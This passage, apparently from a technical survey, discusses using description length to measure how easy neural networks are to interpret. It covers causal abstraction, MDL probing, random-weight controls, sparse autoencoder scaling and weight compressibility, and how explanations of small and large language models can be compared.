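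Gauderis and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, give a more specific reason for optimism. The regularities that help a network solve a task are often the ones people use to think about it. For example, digits are made of strokes, and the shortest descriptions of handwritten digits used strokes. This is a reason to expect readable parts in networks that do familiar things, such as closing quotation marks. There is less reason to expect them in networks that do things no person knows how to do, such as AlphaZero.

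Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts a reader starts with and on what the reader wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly may need less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

### Other qualities of a good explanation

In their companion paper on evaluating explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the qualities that philosophers of science have considered reasons to prefer one explanation to another, which they call explanatory virtues. One of these is simplicity, which can mean conciseness, the number of entities, or Kolmogorov complexity. The three may rank explanations differently.

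The two-part code covers several of the other virtues. Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data, which determines the length of the corrections. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves

log(accuracy) − complexity.

If we measure complexity by description length, an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit to it shortens the two-part message, which consists of the explanation and the data encoded with its help.

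Another virtue, co-explanation, is how much better an explanation accounts for the data together than one item at a time. Suppose an explanation gives each of two outputs an even chance of being yes, but predicts that they always agree. It gives (yes, yes) a probability of 1/2, while the separate probabilities multiply to 1/4. Its co-explanation is the log of the ratio of these probabilities, log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A code that sends each output separately can't save this bit, just as separate codes for features can't use the correlations between them.

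The bit count leaves out other virtues of an explanation. A fruitful explanation succeeds on data its author had not seen. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit was fruitful because it correctly predicted that the full model would fail on long nested lists. A falsifiable explanation makes clear predictions that could turn out wrong. A nomological explanation uses general laws about networks instead of facts about a single network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations.

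They define the virtues as signs that an explanation is true, so an explanation with all of them may still be hard to understand. The virtue closest to ease of understanding is conciseness under a background theory, which depends on whose background theory is used.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

A one-line explanation, such as "this network compares the two halves of its input", can leave out a lot of information about how its words relate to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such an explanation can leave out in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm.

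In one task, the network reads four vectors and has to answer whether "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" are both true or both false. A simple algorithm makes the two comparisons and checks whether they agree. To test whether the network does this, the researchers look for the place where it stores the result of the left comparison. They run the network on an input where both pairs match, so the answer is yes. Then they replace the stored result with the one from another input, where the left pair differs. The algorithm now answers no. If the network also switches to no, the swap counts as a success. The score is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

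The stored result may be spread over many neurons, so the researchers need a map that translates the activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Most earlier work allowed only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists between a network and any algorithm for its task, provided that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable,
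- no layer loses any information about the input,
- every output is reachable from every layer,
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, and
- the network solves the task.

An unrestricted map can do the algorithm's computation itself. If a layer's activations identify the input, the map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable, and, after a swap, produce activations that lead to the required output.

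The experiments went beyond the proof by including networks that could not do the task at all. On the comparison task, a nonlinear map reached more than 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on working out who receives something in a sentence about two people. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size.

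Training may fail to find a perfect map even when one exists. For an algorithm that first copies x₁, every kind of map stayed at about 50%, which the researchers attribute to the nonlinear maps being too small. When the test sentences for the language models contained names that the map had not seen in training, its score was low. This suggests that the map had learned about particular names rather than how the model stores sentence structure.

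The experiments also show that the complexity of the map matters. An eight-layer map matched the 410-million-parameter model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later in training, and a linear map came close only for the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that a simpler map is better evidence that the network really uses the algorithm, but they say they cannot justify this formally and know of no principled way to trade the map's complexity against its accuracy.

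Description length at least measures the map and the algorithm in the same unit. A linear map of the kind Sutter and colleagues used for the comparison task, on 16 neurons, has 120 free numbers, or 840 bits at 7 bits each, which is probably more than the algorithm takes to state. Nonlinear maps need more bits the deeper and wider they are. Sutter and colleagues did not count these bits, but under any measure that omits them, the untrained model's perfect match would count as a very short and accurate explanation.

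### Charging for the link

A similar problem came up earlier with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the property by itself, so high accuracy doesn't show that the activations represent it clearly. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

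"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" uses two codes. In the variational code, the sender transmits the probe's weights and then the labels. Weights that don't need to be precise take fewer bits, so a simple probe takes few bits to send. The online code is the prequential code that Blier and Ollivier used for image labels, with a probe as the network. Its message is short when the probe learns from few examples.

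Voita and Titov tested the measure on ELMo, an early language model, with about 950,000 words and 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they used a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag. These tags have nothing to do with language, so only the probe can learn them. The table lists results for the real tags first, then for the random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (thousand bits) | Online code (thousand bits) |
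|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

In layer 0, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags take over 60% more bits to encode. In layer 1, the accuracies are only 6 points apart, but the real tags take 0.09 bits per word and the random ones about 0.49. The two codes agree closely, although one includes the size of the probe and the other reflects the number of examples it needs.

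Description-length probing could also be applied to causal abstraction. The data would be the outcomes of the swaps, and the message would contain the map and its mistakes, so a map that had memorised names would take many bits. Sutter and colleagues mention description-length probes only as one of several responses to the trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy, and they say the probing literature never settled that debate. Even when the map's bits are counted, the total measures how hard it is for a classifier to extract a concept that people have already labelled, not how hard the concept is for a person to understand. The method also can't be used for a concept nobody has labelled.

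### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to their emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for running many tests at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods can also find patterns that mean nothing. Feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

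The paper proposes running the same method on copies of the network with randomised weights, and counting a finding only if it clearly exceeds what the copies give. The probability that the trained network beats all of 20 random copies by chance is 1/21, or just under 5%. For probes, this test removed some false findings and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not apply its random-network test to description lengths, but they need it as much as other scores do. A random network still receives real text, so its activations keep some of the text's regularities, and a sparse autoencoder might compress them quite well. The number of bits saved on a trained network would then mean little without comparing it to the number saved on random copies at the same tolerance. Descriptions of the weights have a similar problem, because if a computer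 generated a random network's weights from a 64-bit seed, a short program plus the seed describes them exactly.

The control can show that an explanation reflects something the network learned, but neither the control nor simplicity can identify the right explanation. The paper cites work in which many incompatible circuits remained after researchers had selected for both faithfulness and small size. It also constructs an example with two equally small explanations that mirror each other, so simplicity can't decide between them. The paper exempts studies of what people understand from its framework because those studies examine the reader rather than the network.

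### Observers with limited computing power

Kolmogorov complexity allows the receiver unlimited time, so a training recipe or a random seed can count as an excellent description of a network. A measure for readers with limited time would have to rule out such descriptions. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that epiplexity, introduced by Finzi and colleagues, might model human readers better.

Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Finzi and colleagues define it as the information in the model that gives the data their shortest description within the observer's limits. A simple estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. Suppose a network trains on four batches of 1,000 tokens, with losses of 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits per token. Sending the batches one by one takes 12,000 bits. Sending them all at the final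 loss of 2 would take 8,000, so the estimate is 4,000 bits. Voita and Titov use the same subtraction to find the description length of a probe under the online code.

The loss never falls on the output of a good random number generator, so the epiplexity is zero. An observer with unlimited time could find the seed and predict everything, but the network can't. The same data can therefore have different amounts of structure for different observers.

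Epiplexity is more realistic than Kolmogorov complexity because it accounts for the observer's computational limits, but it doesn't measure how easy something is to understand. Finzi and colleagues developed it for choosing training data, where a high value is desirable because the model has more to learn. The observer in their measurements is a neural network, whose limits are very different from a person's. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components. A bounded measure for human readers would need to include a limit like this, which a network that trains on billions of tokens doesn't have.

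### Missing tests with people

None of these papers compares description length with people's ratings of the same explanations, or with what people can predict after reading them. Gauderis and colleagues report no experiments. In the digit experiment, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey looked at samples of the features themselves. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored explanations automatically, but compared the scores with sparsity, not description length.

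The time a person takes to understand an explanation is a rough proxy for how easy it is to understand. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit has 4 edges, or about 130 bits at 33 bits per edge, and the researchers needed about a day to work out what it does.

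## Can description lengths be compared between small and large networks?

The size of language models keeps growing, so it matters whether a network with a hundred times as many parameters is a hundred times harder to explain or only slightly harder. Answering this in bits means comparing explanations of two different networks, and the investigator has to make four choices first and apply the same ones to both:

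1. The code, including how precisely it records each value and whether the message contains the dictionary. Two reasonable languages can rank the same networks in opposite orders.
2. The tolerance, meaning how much error the explanation may leave and in what unit.
3. The inputs the explanation has to cover, meaning both the kind of text and the number of tokens.
4. What to divide the bits by, such as tokens, activations or parameters.

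For sparse autoencoders, it is easy to use the same code for small and large networks, because the bound L0(B + log₂ D) applies to a network of any size. But any one of the other choices can reverse the result of the comparison.

### Dividing the bits

The GPT-2 autoencoder uses about 65 of its 25,000 features per token, which takes 1,405 bits at 7 bits per value, against 5,376 bits for the raw activations. A larger network might have 4,096 activations per token, and an autoencoder with the same tolerance might use 150 of a million features. Describing a token with these features would take 150 × (7 + 19.9) ≈ 4,040 bits, against 28,672 for the raw activations.

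The table divides these lengths in several ways. It assumes that the small network has 12 layers and a loss of 4.6 bits per token, that the large one has 32 layers and a loss of 3.0 bits per token, and that every layer takes the same number of bits to describe. Guessing uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary would take 15.6 bits per token.

| Measure | Small network | Large network | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
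| Bits per token, one layer | 1,405 | 4,040 | Small |
| Bits per token, all layers | 16,860 | 129,280 | Small |
| Share of the raw activations' length | 26% | 14% | Large |
| Bits per activation | 1.8 | 1.0 | Large |
| One layer's bits per bit saved in predicting the next token | 128 | 321 | Small |

The large network takes 2.9 times as many bits per layer, but its autoencoder compresses the activations almost twice as well. The number of bits per token measures how much a reader has to take in, while the compressed size as a share of the raw size measures how wasteful the raw activations are as a code. Adding 768 always-zero activations to GPT-2 would double the bits needed to send the raw activations at 7 bits each and reduce the share to 13%, without changing what the network does. I think the number of bits per token is more relevant to a reader, but it counts against a network for doing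 more.

Real autoencoders show how much description length as a share of the raw activations' length can mislead. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released autoencoders for five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with the same dictionary sizes and L0 targets for every model. With 262,144 features and an L0 of 100, the bound is 2,500 bits per token for all five. That is 56% of the raw length for the smallest model, which has 640 activations per token, and 9% for the 12-billion-parameter model, which has 3,840. The researchers fixed the message length in advance, so we can't learn anything about the models from the equal lengths or the unequal shares. Any difference between the models would be in the reconstruction error.

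### How many tokens to cover

Which network looks easier to explain can depend on the number of tokens, because the sender transmits the fixed part of an explanation only once. Suppose explanation A takes 10⁷ bits and adds 0.5 bits per token to the loss, while explanation B takes 10⁹ bits and adds 0.1. Over N tokens, the totals are 10⁷ + 0.5N and 10⁹ + 0.1N. They are equal at N = 990,000,000 / 0.4 ≈ 2.5 billion.

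| Tokens to explain | A, in millions of bits | B, in millions of bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 60 | 1,010 |
| 1 billion | 510 | 1,100 |
| 2.5 billion | 1,260 | 1,250 |
| 10 billion | 5,010 | 2,000 |

If A explains a small network and B a large one, the small network is easier to explain on fewer than 2.5 billion tokens, and the large one is easier on more than that. Larger networks probably need explanations with a larger fixed part, so small networks will tend to seem easier to explain on short samples of text.

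The two autoencoders above show the same effect once the message includes the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, the small network's dictionary takes 134 million bits and the large one's takes 28.7 billion. Spread over a million tokens, the large dictionary alone adds 28,672 bits per token, as many as the raw activations take. The large network therefore has the lower share only when the collection exceeds about 8 million tokens.

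No value of N is obviously right. An auditor with a thousand transcripts might have a million tokens, while OpenAI trained its largest autoencoder for GPT-4 on 40 billion. The comparison also depends on the kind of text. On children's stories, a large network may use few of the abilities that a small network lacks, so its explanation could be about as short as the small network's.

### Equal variance and unequal loss

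The hypothetical comparison assumed that both autoencoders had the same tolerance. Researchers often express tolerance as the share of variance in the activations that an autoencoder may leave unexplained, but errors of the same size by this measure can affect a network's predictions very differently. McDougall and colleagues found this even within single models. Autoencoders for the residual stream, which carries information between layers, left about the same share of variance unexplained as those for attention and MLP outputs, but they consistently increased the model's loss more.

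Another common score measures how much of the loss added by setting the activations to zero is recovered by an explanation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reported 98.2% on this score for an autoencoder with 16 million features in one layer of GPT-4. They consider the figure misleading, because removing a whole layer's activations damages the network so much that even a poor explanation scores well. If removing them added 10 bits per token, for example, the missing 1.8% would still be 0.18 bits per token.

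They suggested measuring the share of training compute recovered instead, as Bushnaq and colleagues later did for their decomposition. The GPT-4 autoencoder recovered 10%, which is much lower than 98.2% and easier to interpret.

Neither equal error in bits nor equal shares of training compute make networks of different sizes comparable. Suppose doubling the training compute lowers a small network's loss by 0.1 bits but a large network's by only 0.05, because returns diminish. An explanation that adds 0.3 bits to the loss then undoes three doublings for the small network, which leaves 1/8 of its compute, and six for the large one, which leaves 1/64. Two explanations with equal error in bits can therefore differ eightfold in the share of compute they preserve. Matching the shares instead would give the two networks different errors in bits. The share is also relative to each network's own compute,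 and a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would presumably still be far more capable than GPT-2.

### How dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues also measured how the error falls as the dictionary grows. For GPT-4, they fitted the law

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k),

where n is the number of features, k is the number active on each token, and the error is a share of the variance. Only the first term shrinks as n grows. The second is a floor that no dictionary gets below at that k, and they say the law holds only while k is small compared with the number of activations.

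The law can be used to estimate description lengths for a large model. To leave 30% of the variance unexplained, an autoencoder with 128 active features needs a dictionary of about 415,000 features, and one with 32 active features needs about 15.7 million. At 7 bits per value, the bound gives 3,285 bits per token for the first and 989 for the second. Two descriptions of the same layer at the same tolerance can therefore differ in length by a factor of 3.3, which is more than the factor of 2.9 between the invented small and large networks. A fair comparison between networks has to use the shortest description of each.

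Which description is shortest again depends on the number of tokens. OpenAI has not published how many activations GPT-4 has per layer, but with 4,096 the wider dictionary would take an extra 440 billion bits. It would make up for this after about 190 million tokens. At a tolerance of 15%, neither autoencoder would be accurate enough at any width, because their error floors are 20% for k = 32 and 18% for k = 128.

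Gao and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 32 active features on a series of models that share GPT-4's design but differ in size. Larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and the error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. If the part of the error above the floor is proportional to n^(−α), halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many features. That is 47 times as many for α = 0.18, roughly the value for GPT-4 at k = 50, and 1,024 times as many for α = 0.10.

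This growth barely affects the number of bits per token. A dictionary 1,024 times larger adds only 10 bits to the index of each active feature, or 320 bits per token at k = 32. Nearly all of the growth is in the dictionary and in the work of interpreting its features, which the usual formula omits.

The work of reading a model's features may grow faster than the model itself. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 433 interpretable features for a model with half a billion parameters and 14,022 for one with 8 billion, which is 32 times as many features for 16 times as many parameters. At one minute per feature, reading them all would take about 7 hours for the small model and six working weeks for the large one. But the two models come from different families, Qwen and Llama, and the researchers increased the number of active features with the width of the model, so some of the growth may come from these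 differences rather than from the number of parameters.

Newer work suggests that no single scaling law covers a whole network. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar law, without the floor, to each layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, using 844 published autoencoders. The exponent came within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181 at five sixths of the way through the network, where OpenAI had measured GPT-4. It was lower in the middle layers, so a wider dictionary helped less there. The result of comparing a small network with a large one could therefore depend on the layer.

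Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences to the shape of the activations. If the activations lie near a curved surface, a combination of a few straight directions can only approximate it. To isolate the effects of shape, they trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell as the autoencoders got wider, and the curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. In both Gemma models, measures of shape predicted the exponents of held-out layers better than depth did. The evidence is limited because most layers had autoencoders of only two widths, and the wider ones had different training budgets.

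*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines whether multidimensional features could make scaling pathological. A wider dictionary might then describe the same few structures in finer detail instead of finding rarer ones. The training data can also distort a comparison. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models error as a function of dictionary width and the diversity of the training activations. If one network's autoencoder were trained on text with too little variety, its error would be higher than its width requires, and the network would seem harder to explain than it is.

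### Compressing the weights

Describing the weights avoids having to choose an autoencoder. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, studied how many bits a network's weights need at a given tolerance. Their theory uses the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how much room there is around the trained weights. Take all nearby settings of the weights that raise the loss by at most ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so picking out a point in it takes about

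λ log₂(1/ε) bits.

If λ is small, many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so the sender can state the weights less precisely. One example compares three models with two parameters each. The first needs both parameters and has λ = 1. In the second, one parameter has no effect, so λ = 1/2. The third has a more complicated redundancy, with λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of 1/256, their weights take about 8, 4 and 2 bits to describe, respectively.

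For the models of classical statistics, λ is half the number of parameters, but it can be much lower for neural networks. Urdshals and colleagues tie λ to description length by proving that some two-part code can send n data points with only about λ log n more bits than the best possible code. A network with d parameters needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter.

They tested this on the Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5, and recorded the number of levels at that point. They also estimated λ by sampling weights near the trained ones. Within each model, λ and the number of levels rose together during training. Over a range of checkpoints they selected for each model, a straight line fitted the relationship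 with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Both quantities mostly rise during training, so they would correlate even if they were only loosely related. Urdshals and colleagues note that a plot of the number of levels against training time looks similar. Their formula also predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of levels, but they describe the number itself as rising linearly.

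The correlation is almost no evidence about the effect of model size, because each line runs through the checkpoints of a single model. Comparing λ between models requires estimates on the same scale, but Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings. One of these, the learning rate, was about 300 times larger for the smallest model than for the largest. Another compression method, which replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones, has a different problem. Most of the smaller models' parameters are in the embedding tables, which the researchers did not compress, so the compressed model was always nearly as large as the original. The method would therefore make small models look incompressible regardless of what they had learned.

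The comparison also depends on whether description length is divided by the number of parameters. If a 14-million-parameter model needed 6 bits per parameter and a 6.9-billion-parameter model needed 4, the larger model would be more compressible per parameter, but its full description would be 27.6 billion bits long, about 330 times the length of the smaller model's. The code itself also differs between the two models. The theory gives short descriptions to whatever occupies a large volume of the possible weights of a given architecture, so a sender and receiver who share a small architecture use a different code from those who share a large one.

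Compressed weights are also not a short explanation. The 27.6 billion bits would fill a 3.5-gigabyte file, and rounding generally leaves the connections in place, so a person who received the file would still have to work out the same computation. For a receiver who knows the architecture, the rounded weights do set an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation at that tolerance. But the tolerance is loose, since 0.5, assuming the usual unit of nats, is more than twice the 0.23 nats that set Bushnaq and colleagues' model back to the equivalent of 12% of its training compute. Urdshals and colleagues add that much of a model's capacity goes to memorised text, which may be irrelevant to any particular ability, so a description of one ability could be far shorter than a description of everything the model learned.

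### Comparing whole curves

The case for comparing networks of different sizes is strongest when we compare their whole curves of description length against error, rather than a single number per network. The error here is cross-entropy loss, one of the tolerances that Ayonrinde and colleagues allow. Any two language models can predict the same text, so this loss means the same thing for both.

The curves could still lead to conflicting answers. Suppose the small and large networks from the first example, with losses of 4.6 and 3.0 bits per token, need the following explanations.

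| Loss with the explanation in place | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 bits | 10 million bits | 20 million bits |
| 4.7 bits | 200 million bits | 50 million bits |
| 3.4 bits | out of reach | 800 million bits |

If an explanation may raise each network's loss by 0.4 bits, explaining the small network takes 10 million bits and explaining the large one takes 800 million. If both explained models must instead reach a loss of 4.7 bits, the small network's explanation is four times as long as the large one's. This could be because 4.7 is nearly the lowest loss the small network can reach, so its explanation has to include most of its peculiarities, while the large network can reach that loss with only its simplest parts.

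The objection to all such comparisons is that a larger network does more, so there is more to explain. Fixing the loss at 4.7 bits ensures that both explanations predict equally well, but it leaves out the 1.7 bits by which the large network does better. That difference probably comes from the abilities someone would most want explained. Two explanations with the same average loss may also cover different things, such as French in one and Python in the other.

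Another problem with measuring error only by loss on text is that the explanation doesn't have to match the network. Any predictor with a loss of 4.7 bits would count, even one unrelated to the network. In *ScopeSAE*, replacing the original activations with the reconstructions lowered the loss on every model tested, so the explanation has negative error by this measure, even though the reconstructions differ from what the network computed. Comparing the explained model's predictions with the network's own, using KL divergence, avoids this. But then each curve reaches zero error only when the predictions match those of its own network, and there is again more to explain in the larger network.

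The objection is much weaker if both networks have the same behaviour. The weight-sparse models are the clearest case, because their circuits for the same 20 tasks shrank as the models grew at a fixed L0. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) added a module of concepts to its models and found that all four of its interpretability metrics improved as training compute increased a thousandfold. Those metrics don't measure description length, so this doesn't show that the larger models have shorter explanations. Both results come from models designed to be interpretable, and ordinary models may behave differently.

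### When two networks share an algorithm

If a small and a large network solve a task in the same way, one explanation of the algorithm could serve for both. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test this without stating the algorithm. They change the parts of each network outside the circuit for the task, which gives variants that should still use the original network's algorithm. They then check whether a linear map translates better between the activations of two variants of the same network than between those of one variant of each network.

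If both networks use the same algorithm, a variant should be about equally likely to be closer to either, and the score is 1. If variants of the same network are always closer to each other than to variants of the other network, the score is 0. Sun and Toneva checked the test on small transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. The score was high for networks with the same algorithm, 0.43 on average between different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

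Sun and Toneva then applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence about two people. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of all sizes use one circuit for this task and GPT-2 models use another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B counted as equivalent, so they conclude that interpreting the smaller model is enough for this task.

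Sun and Toneva mention an earlier finding that circuits in larger models need more components even when the interpretation stays the same. This finding helps to separate two parts of a description, the algorithm and its mapping onto the network. Suppose a circuit has 10 attention heads in Pythia-160M and 25 in Pythia-2.8B. Naming a head takes 7.2 bits in the small model, which has 144, and 10 bits in the large one, which has 1,024. The lists of heads therefore take 72 and 250 bits, while the statement of the algorithm is equally long for both. The difference in description length comes from specifying where the algorithm is in each network, and the reader has to learn the algorithm only once.

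The test has limits for comparing networks of different sizes. It requires a known circuit, which determines which parts can safely be changed, and Sun and Toneva took their circuits from earlier work. For a broad task such as predicting the next token, they expect a search for the circuit might return the whole network. Equivalence also depends on the level of detail. If an interpretation specifies only which outputs go with which inputs, any two networks that give the same answers are equivalent, however differently they compute them. The two smallest Pythia models in the comparison also scored as unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models that use a different circuit.

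The test also applies only to tasks that both networks can do. It could let a researcher study a small network in place of a large one on sentences about two people, and perhaps on many other simple tasks. To explain an ability that only the large network has, the researcher would have to study the large network directly.
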